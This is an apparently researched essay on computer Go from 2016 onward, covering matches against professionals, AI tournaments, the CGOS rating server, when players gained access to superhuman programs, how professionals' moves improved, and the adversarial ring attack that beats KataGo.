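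On 27 April Golaxy played Black against Ke Jie in Fuzhou and won after 145 moves. China Daily's *Ke Jie defeated by domestic AI Go program* (2018) called this his second loss to a program in an open contest, after AlphaGo, which excludes his online losses to Fine Art. The company then reported 40 wins in 41 games against other strong players. It gave no time limits or hardware for any of these games, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the totals. Still, Ke's loss was public, and a false claim of beating a player as well known as Park would have been easy to expose.

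### ELF OpenGo and unlimited time

Facebook's test of its ELF OpenGo prototype in spring 2018 is the best documented of these matches. Tian and colleagues hired four Korean professionals: Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who were then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five even games against ELF under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, and ELF won all 20. ELF had 50 seconds a move on a single V100 graphics card, enough for about 80,000 playouts, and did not compute during its opponents' turns. The professionals had no time limit. Most games took three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

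The design answers two common objections to games against programs: that people lose because they are short of time, and that they don't try very hard in a casual game. Facebook paid its players, with a significant bonus for beating ELF, so they had reason to try. A program that won 86% of such games would have only about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row, as ELF did, so ELF's true win rate was probably higher than 86%, at least against these four players.

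Facebook chose the opponents and reported the result itself. When Tian and Zitnick announced ELF on 2 May, they gave the score as 14–0, so they had either not finished the series or not counted all of it. Readers may remember a running score even if later games go badly, but ELF won the remaining six games too. The post also needed a correction the next day. It had reported a perfect score against Leela Zero, whose developers pointed out that their program had received less time than intended. Facebook replayed that match. Outsiders could catch such an error because both programs were public, whereas nobody could rerun Golaxy's games.

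In some games, ELF's estimate of its chances of winning suddenly fell, partly because it misread ladders, which are chases across the board where every move threatens a capture. The professionals got ahead this way several times but could not hold the lead.

### Leela Zero's few games and HanDol's last match

Leela Zero played no comparable match. Its best-known early opponent was Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who had beaten Crazy Stone in an even game in June 2016. On 3 March 2018 she lost to the free program AQ, which ran on one GTX 970, a cheap and fairly old graphics card. A player in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) 4p vs. AQ, Sat. 2018-03-03 23:00 UTC* (2018) called it the first time a free open-source program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board.

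Twelve days later, Lee lost to Leela Zero, which ran on four GTX 1080 cards and took about ten seconds a move. Players in Bonobo's (2018) thread, *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*, reported 7,000 to 8,000 playouts a second, which gives roughly as many per move as ELF used against the Koreans. One of them calculated that a single faster card could do as many in 30 seconds. The two games show that free programs could beat a professional in March 2018, but not that they could beat the best professionals, since Lee was 4p and not among the world's leading players.

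The Korea Times' *Korean GO master faces Korean AI in his retirement match* (2019) says that HanDol, a program developed by NHN, had beaten five of Korea's best players. The newspaper elsewhere dates those games to January. In December 2019 HanDol played three games against Lee Sedol, who had announced his retirement because he felt that programs could not be beaten. Lee had a two-stone handicap in the first game and won in 92 moves after an early mistake by HanDol, according to CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019). HanDol won the second game, which had no handicap. Lee again had two stones in the third game, according to The Korea Times. He lost it after 181 moves (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match*, 2020).

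Lack of computing power probably doesn't explain HanDol's defeat. A player wrote in *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019) that HanDol had run two million playouts when Lee made his 78th move, 25 times as many as ELF used for a move. Lee said afterwards that he found it hard to accept HanDol as really strong at handicap Go, and that some of his younger colleagues could probably have won the third game. He may well have been right about handicap games. In even games, HanDol's five earlier wins are stronger evidence of its ability than its single win over Lee, who was about to retire.

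### When each program became superhuman

Fast online games produced the most striking scores, such as AlphaGo's 60–0, which Fortune (2017) described as unofficial, and PhoenixGo's streak of more than 200 wins. The forum member pookpooi dismissed a similar streak in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable* because short time limits favour programs. Zen's record supports this view, since it was 9 dan in fast games on KGS two months before it lost to Cho with two hours a side. However, Fan Hui did better against AlphaGo in fast games than in slow ones. Professionals may also use online games to try out odd moves because little is at stake. A long streak against many leading players is therefore good evidence of superhuman fast play, but weaker evidence about slow games.

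The dates below are those by which the evidence is convincing. The programs may have been superhuman earlier.

| Program | Main evidence from human opponents | Superhuman by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZenGo | 5 wins in 11 championship and exhibition games | not shown |
| Fine Art | 30 wins in 34 games giving two stones | January 2018 |
| Golaxy | 28 wins in 30 games without komi, then a win over Ke Jie | April 2018 |
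| PhoenixGo | more than 200 straight wins online | April 2018, in fast games |
| ELF OpenGo | 14–0, later 20–0, against players with unlimited time | 2 May 2018 |
| HanDol | wins over five leading Koreans | January 2019 |
| Leela Zero | a win over one 4p professional | not datable this way |

Fine Art's date is probably the most pessimistic, because it could easily have been superhuman by the summer of 2017, but nobody arranged a match that would settle it. By March it was already winning most of its games against Ke Jie. One of the games in the streak that pookpooi discussed was against the version of Fine Art that played in the March 2017 tournament, and pookpooi took the two-stone handicap as a sign of how much the program had improved in eight months. HanDol's date is the least certain, because a program exactly as strong as its opponents would win five games out of five about 3% of the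 time.

KataGo is not in the table because its reputation comes from games against other programs. It beat ELF OpenGo, which had beaten professionals, and later versions are much stronger. This is good evidence that KataGo is better than professionals in ordinary play, but it also turned out to have a weakness that amateurs could exploit.

### How an amateur can beat KataGo

Players had long known that they could beat a program by studying it. According to computer-go.info, the program HandTalk received a 13-stone handicap against three trainee professionals in 1995 and beat two of them. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, gave it 20 stones and won, though the version he played may have been weaker. The site's editors thought such weaknesses had become harder to exploit since 2008, because the randomness in MCTS makes a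 program's blunders less predictable.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) automated the search for weaknesses. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. During its search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more deeply.

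The first adversary exploited a technicality in the computer rules that KataGo used, which count stones left on the board as alive even if they are doomed. It got KataGo to end the game before capturing those stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

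| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 playouts per move. Ten million playouts would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so deeper search is not a practical defense against the adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo. The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

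Without further training, the same adversary won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 playouts a move and 6.1% against Leela Zero at up to 40,000, according to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The 3.5% rate is too low to show that the adversary did better against ELF than the Korean professionals did, because a player with a 3.5% chance of winning each game would lose 20 in a row about half the time.

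Human players transferred the attack to other programs much better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine stones, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 playouts per move. Other players used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo and Fine Art, the program that had given Ke Jie two stones.

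The dates in the table still stand because the professionals of 2018 did lose, but this limits what "superhuman" means there. The professionals were trying to play good Go, and most had only a handful of games to find a weakness. If they had known about the ring, some would probably have beaten ELF.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win against the new network at 32 playouts, losing all 50 games. After more training it won 47% at 4,096 playouts, again by capturing a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence:

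- **More training on known attacks.** KataGo's December 2023 network lost 65% of games to a retrained adversary at 4,096 playouts. The developers added positions from that attack, and yet another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 playouts.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary. The last one still won 42% at 65,536 playouts, and a separately trained one won 81% at 512, with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended network.
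- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional level and lost to ring attacks as well.

The last result makes the network's design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that trains only against itself mostly encounters positions that it tends to play for. If neither copy tries to capture large rings, the network gets little training in judging them, and a search that relies on the same network repeats its mistake. Strong professionals seldom aim for large rings either, so a program can play against these professionals for years without revealing the fault, while a prepared amateur can aim for a ring from the opening.

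## Computer Go tournaments from 2016 to 2019

Companies that tested their programs against professionals usually chose the opponents and conditions themselves, whereas tournament organisers set the time limits and pairings. Tournament results are therefore better evidence of which programs led at a given date.

Most events began with a Swiss-system stage, in which no program drops out and each round pairs programs with similar scores. The top programs then played a knockout or a smaller league. The table covers the ten main events. "Open" programs had public code or network weights, although their developers sometimes entered a different network from the public one. Where the table has two field sizes, the higher comes from the event list at computer-go.info and the lower from Power. Dashes mark gaps in the record.

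| Date | Event | Field | Winner | Runner-up | Best open program | Known hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 March 2016 | 9th UEC Cup, Tokyo | 32 | Zen | DarkForest | Ray, 6th after day one | Zen and Crazy Stone: no GPU; CGI: 4 GPUs |
| 18–19 March 2017 | 10th UEC Cup, Tokyo | 29 or 30 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo | Rayn, 3rd | DeepZenGo: 4 Titan X |
| 16–17 August 2017 | 1st World AI Go Open, Ordos | 12 | DeepZenGo | CGI | Rayn, quarter-finals | – |
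| 9–10 December 2017 | 1st AI Ryusei, Tokyo | 17 or 18 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo | AQ, 4th | – |
| 27–28 April 2018 | World AI tournament, Fuzhou | 8 | PhoenixGo | Fine Art | Leela Zero, 3rd | – |
| June–July 2018 | Tencent competition | 11 | Fine Art | Golaxy | Leela Zero, 2nd in June; AQ and ELF OpenGo, semi-finals | rumours only |
| 13–15 August 2018 | 2nd World AI Go Open, Nanning | – | Golaxy | AQ | AQ, 2nd | – |
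| 15–16 December 2018 | 2nd AI Ryusei, Tokyo | 14 | Golaxy | Rn | Rn, 2nd | no limit in the rules |
| 21–25 August 2019 | 3rd World AI Go Open, Rizhao | 14 | Fine Art | Golaxy | Leela Zero, 4th | – |
| 14–15 December 2019 | 11th UEC Cup, Tokyo | – | Golaxy | AQZ | AQZ, 2nd (released later) | – |

### From Zen to Fine Art and Golaxy

Established programs were still winning tournaments in 2016. The UEC Cup, held at Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications, began in March, four days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, and Zen won it. According to *Densei matches*, either Zen or Crazy Stone had won each of the three previous editions. Zen also won 8 of the year's 12 tournaments on the Go server KGS, some of them on smaller boards, and the equally long-established Aya won the other 4.

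Seven weeks after DeepMind's paper appeared, most of the leading programs already used neural networks. Yamashita (2016), in *UEC cup 1st day result*, wrote that all of the top eight after the first day used deep networks, except perhaps DolBaram. The paper can't have been the only cause. Ti-Rong Wu, a developer of the Taiwanese laboratory program CGI, wrote in the same thread that the team began work on its network in December 2015, before reading the paper, though the paper still inspired them. Zen and Crazy Stone ran their networks on ordinary processors. In April, Zen was using a server with two ten-core chips, according to *Hundred and twenty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament*, so winning a major tournament did not yet require a graphics card.

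A year later Fine Art entered the UEC Cup for the first time and won all 11 of its games, China Daily reported. It beat DeepZenGo twice, in the last round of the first day and in the final. The best open program was Rayn, which finished third, according to a later list of entrants from the Nihon Ki-in. Rayn combined the open-source program Ray with a version of Ray that used a neural network.

DeepZenGo won the World AI Go Open in August, and Fine Art beat it in the final of AI Ryusei in December. Power described AI Ryusei as the successor to the UEC Cup, which had ended after its tenth edition and did not return until 2019. Fine Art won two of the year's three titles and DeepZenGo won the other. The two programs played each other at least five times at these events, and Fine Art won four of the five games with known results. Fine Art was probably stronger, but five games are too few to be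 sure.

The field changed again in 2018. DeepZenGo played its last games in early April, and later that month PhoenixGo won in Fuzhou and Leela Zero came third. Fine Art won all seven of its games in the preliminary stage of Tencent's competition, on 23 and 24 June. Leela Zero came second with six wins and one loss, to Fine Art. Yamashita (2018), in *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June*, posted the full results:

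| Program | Wins–losses |
|---|---|
| Fine Art | 7–0 |
| Leela Zero | 6–1 |
| ELF OpenGo, Golaxy, AQ, Octopus | 4–3 each |
| Northern Light, BADUKi, DolBaram | 3–4 each |
| Raynz, Aya | 2–5 each |

Eight months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, the volunteer project Leela Zero finished ahead of company-backed programs, beating ELF OpenGo and Golaxy. Its win over ELF was especially surprising because ELF had beaten Leela Zero's 25 April version by 198 games to 2 in Facebook's own test. In June, however, Leela Zero used an unofficial, much larger 40-block network, according to a post in the forum thread *“Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition” June 23 + 24, 2017*, begun by trohde (2018).

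Leela Zero did less well in July, when the top eight programs played each other twice, once with each colour. It lost both games to Fine Art and at least one each to ELF and AQ, and did not reach the semi-finals. In the semi-finals, Fine Art beat AQ 3–0 and Golaxy beat ELF 3–2. Fine Art then beat Golaxy 7–0 in the final. Leela Zero was clearly competitive with the other followers by the summer of 2018, but the 6–1 score exaggerated its lead over them.

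Golaxy won the next two tournaments in the table. In August it beat AQ 4–1 in the final of the World AI Go Open. *2nd World AI Open Tournament* (Uberdude, 2018) gives the results of the first four games, and the game-record database Go4Go has the fifth. In December Golaxy won AI Ryusei, according to the sponsor's record of the event, Igo & Shogi Channel's *Result* (2018). By then other developers were using open networks in their entries. Pascutto wrote in the thread *AI Ryusei 2018 result*, begun by Yamashita (2018), that the runner-up, Rn, appeared to use Leela Zero's network. Rn had finished ahead of Golaxy in the qualifying stage. Yamashita's own program, Natsukaze, which came fourth, had learned from 700,000 of Leela Zero's self-play games.

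In August 2019 Fine Art returned to the World AI Go Open and beat Golaxy 4–1 in the final, as Power reported. HanDol came third and Leela Zero fourth. GLOBIS-AQZ came third in the first stage but fifth overall, which disappointed its Japanese supporters. In December it came second to Golaxy at the revived UEC Cup, according to Wikipedia.

No program that was open at the time won any of the ten events. PhoenixGo came closest, since Tencent released it two weeks after it won in Fuzhou. At every event from April 2018 onward, at least one open program finished in the top four (counting AQZ, which GLOBIS released later). The best open programs had usually placed almost as high in 2016 and 2017, but the leaders were weaker then, so placings alone are a poor measure of how much the open programs improved.

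### How single results can mislead

PhoenixGo's title in Fuzhou brought it wide attention (TechNode, 2018). The title doesn't show that Tencent's part-time project had overtaken Fine Art, because the two programs were level across the whole event. *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt*, a thread begun by Vargo (2018), gives the round-by-round results. Fine Art won all five preliminary games, including one against PhoenixGo in the second round. PhoenixGo then won the first two games of the final. One player gave the score between them as 2–2 and linked four games, but one link carries the previous day's date. That game is probably the preliminary one, in which case PhoenixGo won a three-game final 2–1.

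A short calculation shows how little a three-game final can prove. Suppose that Fine Art was the better program and would beat PhoenixGo in 60% of games, a lead of about 70 Elo points. PhoenixGo could still win the final in three ways:

- It wins the first two games: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- It wins the first, loses the second and wins the third: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096.
- It loses the first and wins the other two: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096.

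In total, the weaker program would win the title about 35% of the time. A best-of-seven final would lower this only to 29%.

Lopsided scores are more informative. If Fine Art and Golaxy had been equally strong in July 2018, Fine Art would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning the final 7–0. For that score to have a 5% chance, Fine Art would have to win about 65% of games. These figures assume that the games are independent, but two programs can repeat the same opening. David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave an example in the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github*, begun by Yamashita (2021). He had noticed that some pairs of programs played one very complicated corner sequence, the "flying dagger", in perhaps 30% of their games. In some pairings, the same program would make a mistake there each time and start at a disadvantage. The result of a match between two such programs depends on how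 well they know that sequence as well as on their general strength.

The results of the World AI Go Open in August 2017 were even harder to interpret. Fine Art was a favourite, according to *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (Okun, 2017), but finished third. In the five preliminary rounds, CGI beat both Fine Art and DeepZenGo, and Fine Art beat DeepZenGo. In the knockout, DeepZenGo beat Fine Art in the semi-final and CGI in the final. DeepZenGo won the title, but CGI had the best record in games among the three, with two wins and one loss. DeepZenGo had two wins and two losses, and Fine Art had one win and two losses. Kong Jie, 9p, chose CGI over Fine Art to help him in an exhibition game against the winner.

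Weak entrants also made the results depend more on luck. The program Oracle lost all five of its preliminary games, and in the thread *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*, begun by kris (2017), Uberdude judged it weaker than 20 kyu. Any program paired with Oracle was almost certain to win, and AQ, which was paired with it, qualified for the knockout on a tie-break between four programs with two wins each. A large field also does not necessarily mean strong competition. The 32 entrants at the UEC Cup in March 2016 included GNU Go, an old free program that took part as a guest.

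Ranks below first place in a Swiss stage are also uncertain, because programs meet different opponents. The organiser of the KGS tournaments wrote in *Hundred and thirty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* that its format was good at finding the best program but much worse at finding the second-best. Even first place can mislead, as in the 2016 UEC Cup, where CGI won all seven games on the first day, including one against Zen, but did not reach the final.

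### Unequal hardware and human operators

Tournaments tested each program together with the computer it ran on, and developers could usually use any computer they chose. Igo & Shogi Channel's *Requirements* (2018), the rules of that year's AI Ryusei, set no limit on a computer's specifications and required only advance approval for computers that drew more than 1,000 watts. Entrants could also connect to a remote machine over the internet, so a developer with access to a cluster could presumably have used it.

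Outsiders knew about the hardware in Tencent's June 2018 competition partly through rumour. In Yamashita's thread, Kyle Biedermann wrote that Fine Art was rumoured to use an 80-block zero-style network, twice as deep as AlphaGo Zero's larger one. By his account, Leela Zero ran on six GTX 1080 Ti cards and ELF on a single GPU. If this is right, Leela Zero's win over ELF is weak evidence of which program was stronger on equal hardware. AQ's developer, Yu Yamaguchi, said he had tripled AQ's computing power when it beat Leela Zero in July. AQ had lost to Leela Zero in June, so the extra computing power may have made the difference, but the two programs played too few games to tell.

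It was unclear which version of ELF was playing. Before the start, Uberdude wondered whether the entry would be Facebook's complete program or only its network running in Leela Zero's search, a combination he expected to be weaker. He later wrote that it was apparently the version the Fox Go server had been running. ELF's 4–3 score may therefore understate the strength of the program that had beaten four Korean professionals.

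People also influenced some results. Several operators in the Tencent competition entered moves by hand, and at least a few clicked on the wrong point. In a game against Golaxy, ELF evaluated its dead stones as alive and kept playing until an official stopped the game. AI Ryusei had a stricter rule for manual entry, under which an operator who entered a move other than the program's lost at once.

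### Who was missing

Golaxy won two events in 2018, the World AI Go Open in August and AI Ryusei in December, but Fine Art played in neither. Fine Art had beaten Golaxy 7–0 about two weeks before the World AI Go Open. When they met again in the final of August 2019, Fine Art won four of the five games. Golaxy's 2018 titles therefore show only that it led the rest of the field, and Fine Art was probably still the strongest program that entered tournaments.

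The KGS tournaments were an even worse guide to which program was strongest. Zen won five of the six held in 2017, the last of them in November, eight months after Fine Art had beaten it twice in one weekend. The fields had shrunk to between two and six programs, and in July Zen's only opponents were Leela, Aya and GNU Go.

Okun reported that scheduling conflicts had kept some North American programmers away from the August 2017 tournament, and that Facebook was not actively working on its program. MuGo, the only North American entry, came 11th. Its developer, Brian Lee, had worked on it alone for four months beforehand and said the tournament had given him a goal.

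DeepMind entered none of the ten events, including the two UEC Cups held before AlphaGo retired in May 2017. The results can therefore be used to rank the programs that followed AlphaGo, but not to measure how far behind it they were. Commentators had to estimate that gap indirectly. In April 2017, for example, Power compared Fine Art with AlphaGo Master by their online games against professionals, the only opponents the two programs had in common. Fine Art had won 75% of its games and Master had won all 60, so Power concluded that Fine Art was not quite as strong.

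### The rating server CGOS

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) offers a steadier record than tournaments held on a few weekends a year, because it runs games around the clock. Developers connect their programs over the internet, and the server pairs them and calculates their Elo ratings relative to GNU Go, whose rating is fixed at 1,800. By January 2021 the rating list was based on 731,369 games.

*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating on the CGOS server over time. On the full board, ratings rose slowly from 2006, when Monte Carlo methods arrived, to 2012, and then jumped in 2016 with deep learning. Ratings on the 9 by 9 board improved little. The timing fits the tournament results, but CGOS was out of service from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't separate the effect of neural networks from other progress made in those years. The server's time limit was also cut from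 20 to 15 minutes in the meantime.

CGOS ratings from different years were not comparable. In January 2021, Coulom connected a new version of Crazy Stone that won nearly all its games against his version from three years before but had a lower rating (Coulom, 2021, *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*). To measure the drift, he connected another version with the same network and hardware as the old one. It reached a rating of only 3,618, compared with 4,065 for the old version. According to the Elo formula, that difference meant the old version should have won 93% of games against a nearly identical program.

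Coulom first suspected that strong programs were losing to weak ones on time, and Yamashita thought that games between versions of the same program also distorted the ratings. Yamashita removed both kinds of game, 19% of the total, and recalculated the ratings. Coulom's old version of Crazy Stone was still rated above his much stronger new one, a result he called "completely wrong".

Coulom then suggested another cause. The old Monte Carlo programs had beaten GNU Go easily and lost easily to programs with neural networks, so their games linked the ratings at the bottom of the scale to those at the top. By 2021 most of them had disappeared. If a Monte Carlo program wins 99% of its games against GNU Go and a neural-network program wins 99% against the Monte Carlo program, each step is worth about 800 Elo points, which puts the neural-network program about 1,600 points above GNU Go. Without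 the Monte Carlo program, the neural-network program would have to win 9,999 of every 10,000 games against GNU Go to earn the same rating. If it lost one game in a thousand because of a crash or a slow connection, it would be only about 1,200 points ahead.

Yamashita added that the server had gone through three eras, dominated by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, and that few games connected Zen with Leela Zero. Comparisons between ratings from the Zen and KataGo eras therefore rely on those few games. Some programs also do unusually well or badly against particular opponents. For example, many zero-style programs misread ladders and can lose to a weaker program that reads them well. A single rating per program cannot represent this. Wu proposed reducing the problem by starting games from varied positions taken from professional play, at around move 20, and having each program play both sides.

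CGOS is more useful for comparing programs that were connected at the same time. In January 2021 the top program was rated 1,076 points above ELF's second network. The lead was 1,240 points excluding games lost on time, and 1,103 points excluding games between versions of the same program as well. The top program was not the same in all three lists. The comparison is still uneven, because ELF's network ran with only 800 playouts per move, a hundredth of the number ELF had used against the Korean professionals.

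The strongest closed programs may also have been missing from CGOS. Yamashita's recalculation, which grouped versions of the same program by name, had groups for Zen, Leela Zero, ELF, KataGo, Crazy Stone, AQ and CGI, among others, but not for Fine Art or Golaxy. The list may be incomplete, but if these two programs rarely or never played there, CGOS results show the open programs' progress but not how far they were behind the leaders. The best public evidence of that gap from these years is still the small number of tournament games.

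## When ordinary players could use superhuman programs

Developers who entered tournaments ran their own software on computers they had chosen for it. Besides a fast enough computer, an ordinary player needed a trained network, a version of the program that ran without compiling, and an interface that showed its analysis on a board. Leela Zero was probably the first free program to offer all three at superhuman strength, in about May 2018.

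### From source code to a usable program

| Date | What became available | What the user needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2017 | Leela Zero's code | graphics drivers and a weights file, though no strong one existed |
| mid-November 2017 | Leela Zero for Windows | the same, but the program still played almost at random |
| April–May 2018 | the interface Lizzie and a superhuman Leela Zero network | graphics drivers and Java |
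| May 2018 | weights of ELF OpenGo and PhoenixGo | some technical skill (at first, PhoenixGo's users had to compile it) |
| October 2018 | Golaxy, for European professionals | an invitation |
| February 2019 | ELF OpenGo for Windows | a Windows computer |
| July 2019 | KataGo for Windows | graphics drivers |

Leela Zero's *Releases*, the project's version notes, state that the first version needed working drivers for OpenCL, a standard that lets programs use graphics chips from different makers. Within three weeks Windows users could download the program, but volunteers had only just begun to train it. On 15 November, a player in the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017) reported that it played "like crazily random". Players therefore had convenient software months before they had a strong network to run on it.

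Lizzie is a free program that shows Leela Zero's suggested moves on the board while the user plays through a game. It had reached version 0.4 by 23 April 2018, according to the forum thread *Lizzie* (2018). By then another free program, GoReviewPartner, could analyse a whole game for later viewing. According to its readme, Lizzie needs Java 8 and downloads the latest network automatically on the first run. When Leela Zero became superhuman, probably by late May, people who already used Lizzie needed only a newer network to get superhuman analysis.

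A good gaming computer of 2017 had enough computing power to run a superhuman program, but nobody had published the weights for one. At the speed Pascutto measured on his gaming card that October, a 40-block network would take 24 seconds to run 4,096 playouts. Wang and colleagues considered that many playouts enough to make a later KataGo network much stronger than the best humans.

KataGo went through the same steps faster. Its June 2019 network came with a ready-made program only for Linux, and that program required Nvidia's CUDA software. A Windows version and support for OpenCL followed in July, according to KataGo's *Releases*. Facebook had released a Windows version of ELF nine months after the weights, offering it as a training aid for players. AQ's developer also released a Windows version, with a smaller variant for computers without a graphics card, according to the thread *ymgaq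 released Windows version of his AQ v2.0.3 bot*.

By October 2019 a 5-kyu amateur was running Leela Zero on a laptop's built-in graphics chip, though only after installing a newer driver by hand. Version 0.7 of Lizzie, announced in the same thread (*Lizzie*, 2019), added toolbars and a settings window. According to Lizzie's release notes, users could now also switch between Leela Zero and KataGo.

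KataGo's developer trained smaller networks for longer than the main run needed, so that people with weak hardware could use them. According to KataGo's training history, a 10-block network is almost as strong as Leela Zero's network 150, which came after the network he considered the start of superhuman play. The 10-block network needs only about an eighth of the computation of a 20-block network. He later found that the newest large networks beat the small ones even on slow computers, as long as those computers could run them at all.

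Hosted services let players use superhuman programs without installing them or owning a graphics card. European professionals who received access to Golaxy in October 2018 could upload a game and choose 1, 3 or 10 seconds of analysis per move, as Kachanovskyi described. At one second per move, a 250-move game takes about four minutes. The European team in a Chinese league had also used Golaxy as its main coach that year. Ordinary players later got similar reviews through KataGo. By late 2022 it was the default program for reviewing games on the Online Go Server and AI Sensei, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the ring attack, describes it as available on all major Go servers.

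Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo were free, unlike the home editions of Zen and Crazy Stone. The only expense left was a computer, and many players already owned one that was good enough.

### When professionals' moves improved

Professionals are not allowed to consult programs during tournament games, so any change in their moves reflects what they learned beforehand. Between March 2016 and late 2017 they could study AlphaGo's published games. A game record shows which moves AlphaGo played, but players have to guess why it rejected others. With their own program, they can try a rejected move and see the reply. Professionals' play should therefore have improved in 2016 and 2017 if they learned mainly from the records, or later if they needed their own programs.

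Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 1.36 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and then estimate the player's winning chances after both:

gap = chances after the program's move − chances after the human's move

If the program's move leads to a 54% chance of winning and the human's to 50%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The gap averaged 3.52 points over all moves. It shrank only slightly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It shrank much more after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, but only in each player's first 50 moves.

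South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little access to Go programs, so the researchers used serving players as a comparison group. They estimated an effect for each month, allowing for differences between players. Most months after Leela Zero's release showed a significant improvement among players outside the military, but only April 2018 did among those serving. Soldiers could play at most one tournament a month, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. They also had less time to practise and fewer colleagues to learn from, which could have limited their improvement even if they had been able to use Go programs.

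Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from seeing how a program evaluates moves, not from its moves alone. Their dates only partly support this. Leela Zero's code came out in October 2017, but the program could not beat strong professionals until about March 2018. DeepMind also published AlphaGo Zero's games in October 2017 and a teaching tool in December, so the later period included new material from DeepMind. Players may also have needed more than a few months to absorb the games released in 2017. Even so, their weak response to 19 months of AlphaGo's games suggests that having their own program mattered more.

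Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used an earlier turning point, the February 2017 version of Leela. They analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, again using Leela Zero to evaluate them. Before that version of Leela appeared, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points, or 30.5%, smaller. Players also matched Leela Zero's first choice more often, as one would expect if they had studied with a Go program.

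February 2017 is a doubtful date for the arrival of superhuman programs, though. The study treats Leela as stronger than any human, but Korean news reports at the time called it only close to professional level. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay by a Go teacher, compares Leela's last version, 0.11, with the top European players. The date also falls weeks after Master's 60 games, so a change at that point could have come from either Leela or those games.

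The study's own numbers point to a gradual change. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, they found a slow improvement of 0.007 points per quarter before February 2017 and an additional 0.116 per quarter afterwards. With q as the number of the quarter, counted from the start of 2015, their estimate of the improvement beyond the old trend is

−1.007 + 0.116 × q

This gives 0.15 points for the second quarter of 2017 (q = 10) and 1.31 points for the last quarter of 2019 (q = 20). A straight line can't show exactly when the improvement sped up, but most of it came well after Leela's release. This is consistent with programs getting better and more players using them over that period.

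Comparisons between groups of players also suggest that access to programs mattered. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who probably had less exposure to AI. Nobody recorded which individuals used a program, so age and country are only rough substitutes for program use. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, told an interviewer that he had used a program since 2017 and looked at its winning chances move by move. The study also reports that the South Korean national team trained with Leela Zero, so a free program was by then good enough for some of the best players in the world.

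### What they learned

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to rate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose after 2016 and 2017. The study treats those two years as one event, so it can't separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of public programs.

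It also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played. In earlier decades, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. After superhuman programs arrived, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

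It is harder to tell whether the professionals understood the new moves or memorised them. Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Move quality still rose when they left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. But a player can use the same memorised corner sequence in thousands of games whose whole-board positions differ, and a memorised move may be KataGo's second choice instead of its first.

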